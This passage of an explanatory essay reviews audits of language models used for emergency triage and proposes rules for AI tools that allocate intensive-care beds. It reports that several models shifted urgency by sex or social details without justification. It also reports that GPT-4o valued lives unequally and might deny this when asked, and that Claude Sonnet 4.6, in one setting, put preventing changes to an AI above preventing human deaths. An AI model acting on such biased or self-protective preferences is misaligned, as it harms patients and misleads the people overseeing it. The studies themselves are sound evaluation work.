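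Omar, Soffer and colleagues published an audit of this kind in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Young and Matthews (2026) report in *EQUITRIAGE* that it tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases (half of them real), with 32 variations in the patient's background, and collected 1.7 million answers. According to Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, the models' recommendations differed without medical justification by patients' race, housing, income and LGBTQIA+ identity.

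Aljohani and colleagues audited ten models that a hospital can run on its own computers. They took 352 records of children from an emergency department and added one line at a time about race, language, insurance, housing, earlier visits, arrival by ambulance and similar facts. They instructed the models to ignore such facts unless they directly changed clinical urgency. Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model, still changed its answer in 16.02 percent of tests. A copy of it that the researchers had trained on about 117,000 case descriptions labelled with nurses' urgency levels did so in only 5.27 percent. Neither size nor medical training guaranteed a low rate. GPT-OSS-120B, which is about 17 times larger than Qwen2.5-7B, and MedGemma-27B-IT, which Google built for medicine, both changed their answers in about 41 percent of tests.

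A model could achieve a low rate by ignoring every added line, so the researchers also added facts that should matter. A line saying that the child was having a seizure made the trained copy's answer more urgent in every case, compared with 86 percent of cases for the original, so the training had not made the model ignore new information. In both versions, about three-quarters of the unwanted shifts were toward a less urgent answer.

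The overall rate is a poor guide to social worth, because adding any line at all can change an answer. Stating that the family spoke English changed the original Qwen model's answer in 19 percent of cases. Comparing opposite lines is more informative:

| Line added to the record | Less urgent | More urgent | Net effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-income neighbourhood | 14.5% | 1.7% | 12.8 points less urgent |
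| Low-income area | 3.1% | 8.5% | 5.4 points more urgent |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% | 17.6 points less urgent |
| Homeless or unstable housing | 2.6% | 15.6% | 13.1 points more urgent |
| White | 8.8% | 7.1% | 1.7 points less urgent |
| Black | 10.5% | 8.5% | 2.0 points less urgent |
| No substance use | 10.8% | 2.3% | 8.5 points less urgent |
| Active substance use disorder | 19.9% | 6.5% | 13.4 points less urgent |

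The model rated poor and homeless children as more urgent than rich and housed ones, the opposite of what a preference for socially valued people would produce. Race made almost no net difference. Substance use is the only contrast in the table in the direction stigma would predict, and its five-point difference among 352 children could be due to chance. A high rate of changed answers therefore shows that a model is using facts it should ignore, but evaluators also need the direction of the changes to tell whom it favours.

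### Subtracting what repetition produces

Some models give different answers when asked the same question twice. To check for this, Aljohani and colleagues ran the same records through every model five times. They excluded one of the ten models, MedGemma-4B-PT, from the audit because it gave five identical answers for fewer than 4 percent of the records. Most of the others never changed an answer between runs.

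Young and Matthews's May 2026 audit shows how much this step can matter. They took 9,346 adult records from a Boston emergency department and made a second version of each with the gender swapped and a matching first name. Five models then assigned an urgency level to both versions. The levels differed in 9.9 to 43.8 percent of pairs, depending on the model. Young and Matthews had decided beforehand to attribute differences in up to 5 percent of pairs to chance, so they concluded that all five models were sensitive to gender.

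But they repeated unchanged records on only one model, Gemini-3-Flash, where 2 of 499 answers changed. Another of their experiments gives a rough estimate of the noise in the other four models. They removed the name, age and gender from both versions of each record and replaced the pronouns with "they". This should have made the two versions identical, so any difference between the answers would be noise.

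| Model | Pairs that differed after the gender swap | Pairs that differed with identity removed | Changes against women for each change against men | Net disadvantage to women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 4.4 points |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.7 points |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.5 points |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | −0.5 points |
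| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | −1.8 points |

Subtracting the noise leaves about 11 percent of pairs for Gemini, so gender and name did affect its answers. It leaves nothing or almost nothing for DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron. The noise estimate may be too high, because removing a patient's age makes some cases harder to judge, which could itself make a model less consistent. Even so, Nemotron's 43.8 percent is not good evidence of gender bias on that scale.

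The direction of the changes is better evidence, because noise should affect the male and female versions equally often. DeepSeek gave the woman the less urgent level in about 8.2 percent of pairs and the man in about 3.8 percent. The 4.4-point difference is the net disadvantage in the last column. Both this difference and Gemini's smaller one are too large to be chance. Nemotron slightly disadvantaged men. The results for GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral are compatible with no preference.

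A modest average can also hide the cases that matter most. Among patients with chest pain, DeepSeek's changes went against the woman 91 times and against the man 10 times. Doctors have long known that emergency departments tend to underrate heart attacks in women, and a model that adds to this problem could do serious harm.

DeepSeek nevertheless passed another common fairness check. At each urgency level it assigned, the hospital had admitted nearly the same share of women and men (58 and 57 percent at level 2). Both results can be true because the admission rate at each level hardly changes if four women in every hundred move down a level. Each of those four may still wait longer than a man with the same symptoms, and a hospital that compared only group averages would not notice.

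Telling the models to disregard demographics had mixed effects. It reduced Gemini's net disadvantage to women from 1.7 points to about 0.6 and barely changed DeepSeek's. GPT-4.1-Nano had been close to even-handed, but with the instruction its answers differed in 38.1 percent of pairs, and men had a net disadvantage of about 4 points. Asking the models to reason step by step made all five agree less with the nurses' levels, and Gemini put 93 percent of patients at level 1. A fairness instruction is easy to add, but a hospital can't assume that it works without testing it on the model it uses.

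### A model trained to copy nurses

Most audits test a model that might give advice, but researchers can also use a model to reproduce past human decisions and then audit that model. In *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict the urgency levels that nurses at Bordeaux University Hospital had recorded. Its predictions agreed with the nurses' ratings about as well as trained staff usually agree with one another.

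A second model then rewrote each of 72,444 test records with the patient's sex reversed. Because the rewriting could also change the symptoms by mistake, two people, one of them an emergency doctor, reviewed 500 of the French rewrites. They found a few missed pronouns at most and no invented medical facts.

The predicted urgency level differed between the male and female versions in 8.4 percent of pairs. The female version was rated less urgent more often than the male version, by a net 1.1 percentage points overall (95 percent confidence interval 0.9 to 1.3) and 2.2 points on records from the Boston hospital. Young and Matthews compared a ratio with a difference in percentage points when they called their own results substantially larger than those of an earlier version of this work. On the net measure, Gemini's 1.7 points is slightly below the Boston figure, and only DeepSeek's 4.4 points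 is clearly above it.

The Bordeaux model's input included the sex of the nurse who made each decision. The gap appeared mainly in records from female nurses and was close to zero in those from male nurses, who handled far fewer patients. Random errors in the model are unlikely to produce this pattern, so it probably learned the gap from the records. The pattern doesn't explain why the nurses' decisions differed.

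Guerra-Adames and colleagues found that the male and female versions of a record differed by about a hundredth of a level on average. If the same net rate applied to every emergency visit in France, about 110,000 women a year would get a less urgent level, but the researchers warn that this is an illustration, not a count of people harmed. Swapping the patient's sex can show that the level changes, but not which level is right. If a man gets level 2 and the same patient as a woman gets level 3, level 3 may be correct and the man may be taking a bed he doesn't need. Finding out which level is right requires information about what happened to real patients.

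### Details that give identity away

When a model reacts to a label, deleting the label sometimes fixes the problem. Guerra-Adames and colleagues removed the patient's sex and all gendered words from Boston records, then retrained their model on them. The gap between men's and women's average predicted levels fell from 0.033 of a level to almost zero, with no loss of accuracy.

Other details can carry the same information as a deleted label. An oral contraceptive on a medication list identifies the patient as a woman, and a postcode can predict income or race. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on 220 records from the same Boston hospital, with a favourable and an unfavourable version of each of 32 background details. For about three-quarters of the details, the two versions led to significantly different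 urgency levels. The model treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of severe illness. In the hospital's data, white patients were more likely to arrive by ambulance than Black patients at the same urgency level.

Changing only the race on each patient's record cannot reveal bias that enters through other information, such as how the patient arrived. In a hypothetical group of 100 white and 100 Black patients who are equally ill, 60 of the white patients and 40 of the Black patients come by ambulance. A model that raises the urgency of 30 percent of ambulance arrivals in each group would move up 18 white patients and 12 Black patients. An auditor who changed the recorded race would find no effect, because the model does not use race. The cost formula that underestimated Black patients' illness did not use race either.

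Zhang's experiment is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it happens, because some of the added lines changed more than one thing. For example, the patient who came by private car had recognised his symptoms promptly, while the patient who came by ambulance had waited for transport, and a delay in reaching hospital is medically relevant.

Young and Matthews also concluded that age was a hidden cue, but the imbalance they attributed to it may come from the gender label in the original records. When they removed the name and gender from DeepSeek's records but kept the age, the changes still went against women 1.25 times as often as against men. The imbalance disappeared only when they removed the age too. However, both versions of a pair have the same age, so removing the name and gender should have made them identical. In the experiment that kept the age, the researchers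 compared each stripped record with the original, which still stated the patient's gender.

### When a social detail is medical

Some personal details should change a patient's urgency. The triage instructions in Zhang's study put a possible ectopic pregnancy, which can cause fatal bleeding, at level 2. Abdominal pain can therefore be more urgent in a 25-year-old woman than in a man her age. It would be dangerous to require an AI system to always give the same answer for both sexes.

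Aljohani and colleagues call every change "sensitivity" and reserve "potential bias" for changes caused by details with no clinical justification. They accept that a recent hospital stay, an ambulance crew's advance warning or danger at home may be relevant. When a record mentioned safety concerns at home, the original Qwen model raised the child's urgency in 33 percent of cases. Raising it broke the model's instructions, but a nurse who saw an unexplained bruise might reasonably do the same.

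The effect of language is harder to classify. The same model raised the urgency of 17 percent of children whose families needed an interpreter, compared with 5 percent of those identified as English-speaking. This could be sensible caution, since staff may not have the full history, or it could reflect a stereotype about immigrant families. To find out, an auditor can state in the case description that an interpreter took a complete history and that nothing is unclear. If the extra urgency disappears, the model was probably using language as a sign of missing information. Any extra urgency that remains needs another explanation.

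The same check works for homelessness, a patient's job or a history of drug use. Clinicians should decide which details are relevant to which complaints before they see any results. Otherwise they can too easily find a medical reason afterwards for whatever the model did.

### How many lives for one

Urgency levels are a coarse measure, because a model might value some people's lives less than others' and still give them all level 2. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) looked for such preferences directly by asking 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions and presented each pair in both orders.

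They then gave each outcome a utility, a number that represents how strongly the model prefers it. Because models are not perfectly consistent, the number varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ². The predicted chance that the model chooses outcome x over outcome y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the difference into a probability. If the averages are equal, the probability is one half. The researchers chose the averages and variances that best fitted the model's choices. The fit was better for more capable models, and the largest models almost never had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in the models.

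To compare lives, they used different numbers of people from each group and fitted a curve:

U = a ln N + b

N is the number of lives, a is how fast utility rises as the number grows, and b is the utility of a single life, since ln 1 is zero. The exchange rate is the ratio of the numbers at which two groups have the same utility. Suppose that a is 0.5 for both groups and that b is 0.45 higher for group B than for group A. Then:

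0.5 ln N_A + b_A = 0.5 ln N_B + b_A + 0.45

ln(N_A / N_B) = 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9

N_A / N_B = e^0.9 ≈ 2.5

About 2.5 lives from group A therefore count the same as one from group B.

Even a fairly weak preference for group B can produce a ratio of 2.5 lives from group A to one from group B. If each single-life utility has a variance of 1 and the gap between their means is 0.45, the model picks the life from group B about 62 percent of the time. Doubling the gap to 0.9 raises the ratio to 6 to 1. If the parameter a differs between the groups, the ratio also changes with the number of lives. With a at 0.6 for group B and 0.5 for group A, one life from B equals 2.5 from A, but 100 lives from B equal about 618 from A, or 6.2 to 1.

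Using this method, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly 10 Christian lives for one atheist life. They noted that the model might deny these preferences if asked directly.

The question gave the model no way to answer that the lives were equal. Mazeika and colleagues partly corrected for this by averaging the answers over both orders of the options. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often chose "A" regardless of what A was, so averaging produced an even split. But this only helps if a model shows indifference by sticking to one letter. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o ranked lives from different countries unequally on a scale with no midpoint, but equally once it could give a neutral answer. *Mind the Gap* (2026) covers 24 models and a wider range of preferences.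 When the models could answer "equal" or "depends", they did so in 48 to 100 percent of questions about their stated preferences.

A model that gives a neutral answer may still have a preference, because training may have taught it to be neutral on sensitive questions. A hospital with one free bed also can't stop at calling patients "equal", though it can draw lots. It is therefore worth testing a model both with and without a neutral option. Forcing a choice shows which patients the model favours when it has to rank them, and adding a neutral option shows whether it still favours them when it can call them equal.

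### The same choice in a different task

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities they measured were stable. They translated the questions into six other languages, changed the punctuation and wording, relabelled the options and placed unrelated computer code before the question. The results hardly changed, but none of these checks changed the task the model was doing when it made the choice.

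In June 2026, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues tested five models for implicit worth judgments in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. The models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, chose among 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in seven world regions, sums of money, animals saved and the shutdown of an AI. They faced the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video script, and again with no task. Each model made 122,500 choices and could reason briefly before each one.

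The broad order of outcomes barely changed between settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. Finer distinctions were much less stable. On average, about 61 percent of a model's outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. Trhlik and colleagues also calculated the ratio of one outcome's utility to another's in each of the five settings. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the median was 3.68 times.

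The setting with no task, which most earlier studies had used, differed from the others more than any setting except the Reddit post, so it was not a neutral average of them. When Claude was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other three settings.

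The factor of 2.47 should be interpreted cautiously. It compares ratios of utilities, whereas Mazeika and colleagues' rates are numbers of lives read off a curve, so one cannot simply divide 10 to 1 by 2.47. A ratio of utilities also becomes unstable when the lower number is close to zero, which probably explains some of the most extreme shifts. The largest and smallest of five uncertain estimates would also differ somewhat even if the setting had no effect. But in a related experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task significantly altered the ranking of countries in 37 percent of comparisons, compared with 10 percent for rewording the question and 5 percent for changing the randomness of the answers. Noise is therefore unlikely to explain most of the instability.

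A weaker version of the original claim holds. Capable models do make consistent choices within one setting, and their broad priorities, such as saving lives before receiving money, carry over to other settings. When researchers forced GPT-4o to choose, it did not treat all nationalities alike, which is a useful finding. But "10 American lives for one Japanese life" describes one model's answers to one kind of question, not a ratio it would apply everywhere. A hospital would learn little from a published exchange rate, since neither study asked the models to triage patients. It would need to test its own system on such choices in the setting where staff will use it.

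### A test plan for a triage system

A hospital that wants to use a language model for triage could combine both methods with records of what happened to its patients:

1. Fix the system. Test the exact model version, instructions and record format that staff will use, because a change to any of them can change the results.
2. Sort the details. Ask clinicians and patients to list facts such as sex, housing, language, job, disability and criminal record, and to decide for which complaints each one is medically relevant.
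3. Measure the noise. Run several thousand unchanged records at least twice, on the same servers that the hospital will use.
4. Swap one detail at a time. Compare opposite values, such as housed and homeless, in several wordings, and count shifts in each direction separately for each type of complaint. Include medical facts that ought to change the level, and test some combinations, such as an older woman with chest pain.
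5. Look for hidden cues. Delete the labels and check whether a simple program can still guess them from the rest of the record. If it can, compare the levels of equally ill patients from different groups.
6. Force some choices. Describe two patients with the same urgency and prognosis who need the same bed, and vary their jobs, families or pasts. Present each pair in both orders, with and without the option of equal priority, and within each task the system will perform.
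7. Compare the levels with outcomes. Let the system assign levels silently while nurses triage as usual, then check who died, needed intensive care or came back within days.

With more records, the hospital can detect smaller effects. If 10 percent of answers change in a swap, 4,000 pairs are enough to measure the net disadvantage to within about one percentage point. Chest pain may account for only a few hundred of those pairs, so the hospital would need extra records for the complaints where a delay is most dangerous.

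In the forced choices, each patient should get the bed about half the time. The hospital can report the actual share, for example that the employed patient got the bed in 70 percent of pairs. This is easier to understand than a number of lives, and it doesn't depend on fitting a curve.

The swaps and the outcomes are most useful together:

| Result of the swaps | Outcomes at the same urgency level | Likely explanation |
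| --- | --- | --- |
| One group moves down | That group turns out to be sicker | The system underrates these patients and may harm them |
| One group moves down | The groups do equally well | The effect is small, or another error offsets it |
| No difference | One group turns out to be sicker | Hidden cues, missing information or later differences in care |
| No difference | The groups do equally well | The tests have found no problem |

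Outcomes are also an imperfect standard. Early treatment can make a dangerous illness look mild in the records, as it did for the pneumonia patients with asthma. Hospital admission is a human decision and may itself be biased. Deaths and emergency operations are more reliable measures but rarer, so a hospital may wait years for enough cases from a small group.

A system can also treat everyone alike and still be unsafe. In Young and Matthews's sample, nurses had put 16.8 percent of patients at level 1, the most urgent, but Gemini put only 1.6 percent there. Swapping the patient's sex in each case would not reveal that problem. The hospital therefore has to check accuracy as well as equal treatment, especially for the sickest patients.

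All of these tests use written records, but a triage nurse also sees how hard a patient is breathing and whether they can walk. If staff describe some patients more dismissively than others, the record is biased before the system receives it, and changing one label won't correct the rest of the note. The records also leave out people who never reached the hospital. Auditors can vary only the details they have thought of, and a model may react to one they missed, such as a patient's hobby.

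## Rules for AI systems that rank patients

Testing can show how a system ranks patients, but a hospital still has to decide how the system should rank them. The earlier cases suggest six rules, and this section uses a hypothetical hospital to show how they would work together.

During an epidemic, the hospital has four free intensive-care beds. It has bought a tool that ranks patients for them and can read their full records, including old bills and letters from social workers. The vendor trained the tool to predict whom the hospital's doctors would have admitted to intensive care in the past. This morning it puts Joseph, Maria, Grace and Irene first. The tool can also estimate each patient's chance of leaving hospital alive:

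| Patient | Without a bed | With a bed | Gain in points | Also in the record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nadia | 20% | 82% | 62 | No fixed address, two missed appointments |
| Tom | 15% | 73% | 58 | Unemployed, uses a wheelchair |
| Irene | 30% | 76% | 46 | Aged 71, lives alone |
| Joseph | 25% | 69% | 44 | Company director, paid for a scanner |
| Sam | 22% | 66% | 44 | Has Down's syndrome, lives in a care home |
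| Maria | 35% | 78% | 43 | Three young children |
| Peter | 10% | 51% | 41 | Served a prison sentence |
| Grace | 40% | 78% | 38 | Intensive-care nurse |
| Walter | 20% | 44% | 24 | Heart failure |
| Three others | | | 5 to 20 | |

### State the permitted reasons before ranking

Before seeing any patients, the hospital's triage committee writes down which factors may affect a patient's rank. It chooses to rank patients by how much treatment would raise their chance of leaving hospital alive, with a lottery when those gains are close. Joseph's donation, Maria's children and Peter's sentence must not affect their rank. Irene's age and Walter's heart failure may affect it only through the survival estimates.

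The Seattle committee had no such list, and its members drew three different conclusions from one man's church work. A reason someone thinks of after reading the files may also be an excuse for choosing a patient they already favour.

No list can cover every case, however. Daniel, the only technician able to repair a failing oxygen plant, might be admitted the next morning. The committee can prepare for this by writing a narrow exception for people who have no substitute and would be back at work before the shortage ends. Grace doesn't qualify, because she would need months to recover. If the committee has missed a case, it can change the list for later patients but not for the current one. That restriction could occasionally lead to deaths, which the hospital would have to accept to avoid writing rules around particular people.

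When a reason is written down in advance, other people can challenge it before anyone dies because of it. It may still be a bad one, like Seattle's preference for heads of families, which also came before its first case.

### Check who enters the pool

The doctors referred eleven patients. The hospital then searched its records for everyone whose breathing and blood pressure met the medical threshold for intensive care, and found three more. One had refused intensive care and one was already improving. The third was Sam, whose ward staff had assumed that intensive care was not for people like him. Sam would have had no chance of intensive care if the tool had ranked only the original eleven, even if it had ranked them fairly.

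The same thing happened to British kidney patients whose general practitioners never referred them to a specialist. It still happens to many people with alcohol-related cirrhosis.

A computer can do most of the search if staff have no time for it in an emergency, as it did when the Pittsburgh hospitals looked for people eligible for a scarce antibody drug. A longer list lowers the other patients' chances without adding a bed, but those chances had been higher only because Sam was missing. The search can't find people who never reached the hospital, so the hospital should later compare admissions from different neighbourhoods and care homes.

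### Keep predictions apart from weights

The tool learned from doctors' decisions, so its original ranking mixes a medical forecast with those doctors' preferences. If the survival estimates are right, giving beds to its first four choices would save 1.71 more lives on average than giving beds to nobody (0.44 + 0.43 + 0.38 + 0.46). Giving them to the four patients with the largest gains in survival would save 2.10. The tool's first four choices leave out Nadia and Tom, who would benefit most, perhaps because doctors seldom admitted patients like them.

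When the forecasts are separate from the weights, statisticians can check the forecasts against what happened to patients, and the committee can defend the weights. The separation is never complete, because choosing which outcome to forecast is a value judgment, as Moorlock and colleagues argued. The committee therefore has to choose the outcome too, and the model should only estimate it.

Patients this ill have usually been given a bed, so the records contain few people who went without one. Forecasts of how patients would do without a bed are therefore less reliable than forecasts of how they would do with one, and their errors carry over into the estimates of gain. This is a good reason not to choose between patients based on small differences in estimated gain.

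### Use chance when patients are close

The fourth-highest gain is 44 points. The committee has set a margin of six points because it doesn't trust the tool to separate patients who are closer than that. Nadia and Tom are far enough above 44 to get beds outright. Irene, Joseph, Sam, Maria, Peter and Grace are within the margin, so they draw lots for the other two beds, each with a one in three chance.

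The draw lowers the average number of extra lives saved from 2.10 to 2.05. If the estimates were exact, it would mean about one fewer life saved in every 21 such mornings, compared with about eight fewer under the original ranking.

A tool with access to full records can nearly always find another difference between two patients. When five were equally urgent, the Seattle committee's members compared the candidates' savings and education, and with more data they would have had more differences to argue about.

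Some extra data would be medical, and Fumagalli argued that decision makers can often find larger differences between patients if they look. The hospital can therefore order another test for all six patients if the test predicts survival. Once it has done the useful tests, it should stop looking for differences. It could then rank the patients by waiting time instead of holding a draw. That might be easier to explain to a public that dislikes lotteries, but it would put Sam last because nobody had referred him.

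### Give reasons and an appeal

Before the draw, staff tell each patient or family which facts they used and what the estimates were. Walter's daughter sees "heart failure" and says he has never had it. The diagnosis belongs to another man with the same name. Correcting the error raises Walter's estimated gain from 24 to 40, so he joins the draw, and each other patient's chance falls from 33 to 29 percent.

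Without that conversation, no one would have found the mistake in time. Sarah Meredith, the British liver patient, had no such chance to challenge her score.

Appeals take time that a patient who can't breathe may not have, so Pennsylvania's remdesivir policy allowed them only over factual errors. Confident families will also appeal more than others, so the hospital can have a staff member check the key facts for every patient who has no visitor. People who object to the rule itself need a separate hearing, which can wait until after the emergency. Appeals are still a weak defence against a bad rule, and very few succeeded at Tygerberg Hospital.

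### Name a person who answers for the weights

The hospital's medical director signs the list of permitted reasons, the choice of outcome and the six-point margin. With a margin of three points, Grace and Walter would have had no chance of a bed, so somebody has to be able to explain why it is six. Otherwise, objections can go unresolved for years. Patients were still asking for a change to the five-year limit in Britain's liver score ten years after a patient group first objected.

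A named director might become a scapegoat for a decision that many people made, or come under pressure from Joseph's friends. Publishing the committee's advice along with the director's decision would reduce the risk of scapegoating. Pressure is easier to resist if the director can change the rule for future patients but has no power to move Joseph up the list. The director also needs the authority to switch the tool off. A vendor can answer for the accuracy of its forecasts, but it shouldn't decide what a hospital owes its patients.

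### European law

The European Union's AI Act imposes stricter duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". It is less clear whether that phrase covers a tool for allocating beds to patients already in hospital. According to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, the draft guidance states only that triage systems "may qualify" as high-risk.

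A hospital probably couldn't avoid the duties by splitting its software into modules. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* says that, under the draft guidelines, one module with a listed use makes the whole system high-risk.

Software that determines who enters the pool can be high-risk too. The European Commission's example is a public authority's system that checks eligibility for breast screening. A system that only identifies people who need preventive care is not high-risk, as long as nobody uses its output to set priorities. The search that found Sam resembles the second system, but its result goes directly into a ranking.

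The high-risk duties include checking training data for bias, keeping records and arranging human oversight. They should reveal bias that a tool learned from past admissions, but they don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the start date for listed uses such as triage moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment postponing it came into force on 27 July 2026. The amendment also gives organisations a broader legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which would help a hospital compare its rankings by ethnicity or disability.

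The Act's ban on social scoring has applied since February 2025. It covers systems that evaluate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is in an unrelated context or out of proportion to the behaviour. A tool that ranked Peter lower because of his prison sentence would come close to this description, since a criminal record has nothing to do with an intensive-care bed. Nadia's missed appointments are a harder case because they come from the health service itself, and the vendor could say they predict how well she will follow treatment. The ban might also not cover a language model that gives a single opinion about two patients and keeps no score.

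The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a listed high-risk system seriously affects them. This would help Walter's daughter, but it doesn't include a right to appeal, and an explanation that arrives after the draw would be too late for Walter.

### The American rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in federally funded health programmes. In 2024 the health department's Office for Civil Rights explained how this applies to "patient care decision support tools", which range from paper flowcharts for pandemic triage to AI. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use inputs that measure a protected trait, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. They had 300 days from 5 July 2024 to comply, according to Crowell & Moring's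 *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* (2024), so the duties have applied since May 2025.

What counts as "reasonable" depends on the hospital. OCR expects more of a large hospital with an IT department than of a small practice, and it considers whether staff used the tool as its developer intended. It doesn't require any particular safeguard. A hospital may be able to justify using age by showing that age is clinically relevant, but OCR scrutinizes the use of race much more closely.

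The rule has a large gap for proxies. OCR says discrimination by proxy is illegal, but it doesn't require hospitals to identify every tool that measures a protected trait indirectly, because there are too many possible measures. A hospital would therefore not have to flag a cost-based score as a measure of race, even though OCR cites the study by Obermeyer and colleagues as evidence of the problem. OCR also calls it a best practice to tell patients which tools a hospital uses, but declined to require this, citing the cost and how often tools change.

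This part of the rule was still in force in 2026. A federal court struck down provisions on gender identity in October 2025, and the notice in the Federal Register (2026) doesn't include the section on decision tools among them. Two other changes may weaken it in practice:

- In July 2026 HHS ended liability for unintended racial disparities under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. It will now treat statistical disparities only as evidence of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* says the change is limited to Title VI. But Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from that law, so a hospital could argue that the same limit applies to its software.
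- In October HHS relaxed its certification requirements for health software, though less than it had proposed, according to Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*. OCR had counted on certified developers to disclose what their tools measure. A hospital would be safer writing that disclosure into its contract with the vendor.

The two laws would treat the invented hospital's possible faults differently:

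| Fault | EU AI Act | Section 1557 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Points for Joseph's donation | Possibly banned as social scoring | Not covered, unless it stands in for a protected trait |
| A lower rank for Tom because of his wheelchair | Bias checks should find it from December 2027 | Prohibited |
| A lower rank for Nadia because of her address | Bias checks might find it | Covered only if it amounts to discrimination on a protected ground |
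| Sam's ward never refers him | Not covered if no software was involved | Prohibited if the reason was his disability |
| No explanation for Walter's family | Right to an explanation | No duty to tell them about the tool |

Neither law specifies which of the permitted reasons the hospital must use, or requires a lottery when patients rank close together. Section 1557 also offers little protection against judgments of social worth, since a person's job, fame and criminal record are not protected traits.

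### Is a clinician who accepts the ranking a safeguard?

Section 1557 applies whether a tool acts alone or assists a clinician, so a hospital isn't exempt just because a doctor makes the final decision. Vendors can point to the doctor's role in answer to many of these worries. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to let a person disregard or reverse their output, and the people overseeing them will have to be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

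A human check sometimes makes little difference. Doctors who used cost-based scores to help choose patients for extra nursing care raised Black patients' share of places, but only about a tenth as much as choosing by predicted health would have. Meredith's doctors reportedly could not override Britain's liver score.

OCR cites more troubling examples from health insurers. A 2023 STAT News investigation reported that UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm in cutting off older patients' rehabilitation care, and ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna rejected claims without reading them. These cases are only indirect evidence about bed allocation, because insurers save money when their staff agree with a refusal and intensive-care doctors have no such motive. But they show that an organisation can keep a human in the process while leaving that person almost nothing to decide.

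The share of rankings that clinicians accept is a poor measure of how well they check them. Suppose a tool gets 10 of every 100 rankings wrong, and a doctor accepts 95 and changes five. If she picks the five at random, she will on average correct half a mistake and spoil four or five good rankings. If all five are mistakes, she halves the error rate.

A hospital can find out which doctors defer to the tool and which judge for themselves by planting known errors in practice cases and counting how many each doctor catches. For some real patients, it can also ask the doctor to write down a judgment before seeing the tool's ranking. If the doctor's judgments nearly always match the rankings, but only when the doctor sees the rankings first, the doctor is probably deferring to the tool.

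Even an attentive doctor can catch only some kinds of error. She may notice that Walter has no sign of heart failure, or that a man who has never been able to speak is fully awake. She is unlikely to notice that a model assigns a less urgent level to women slightly more often than to men, because she never sees the same patient with the sex changed. At the bedside, she also cannot correct a bad choice of outcome or margin, because every ranking it produces will look consistent with the rule.

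Overrides can also bring back judgments of social worth. The committee at Tygerberg ignored its own guidelines when it accepted a woman who had worked for years in the hospital's support group. A doctor who knows about Joseph's scanner might likewise feel that the draw was unfair to him. The invented hospital should let doctors override the tool, but require them to record a reason from the permitted list and have a colleague review it the same day.
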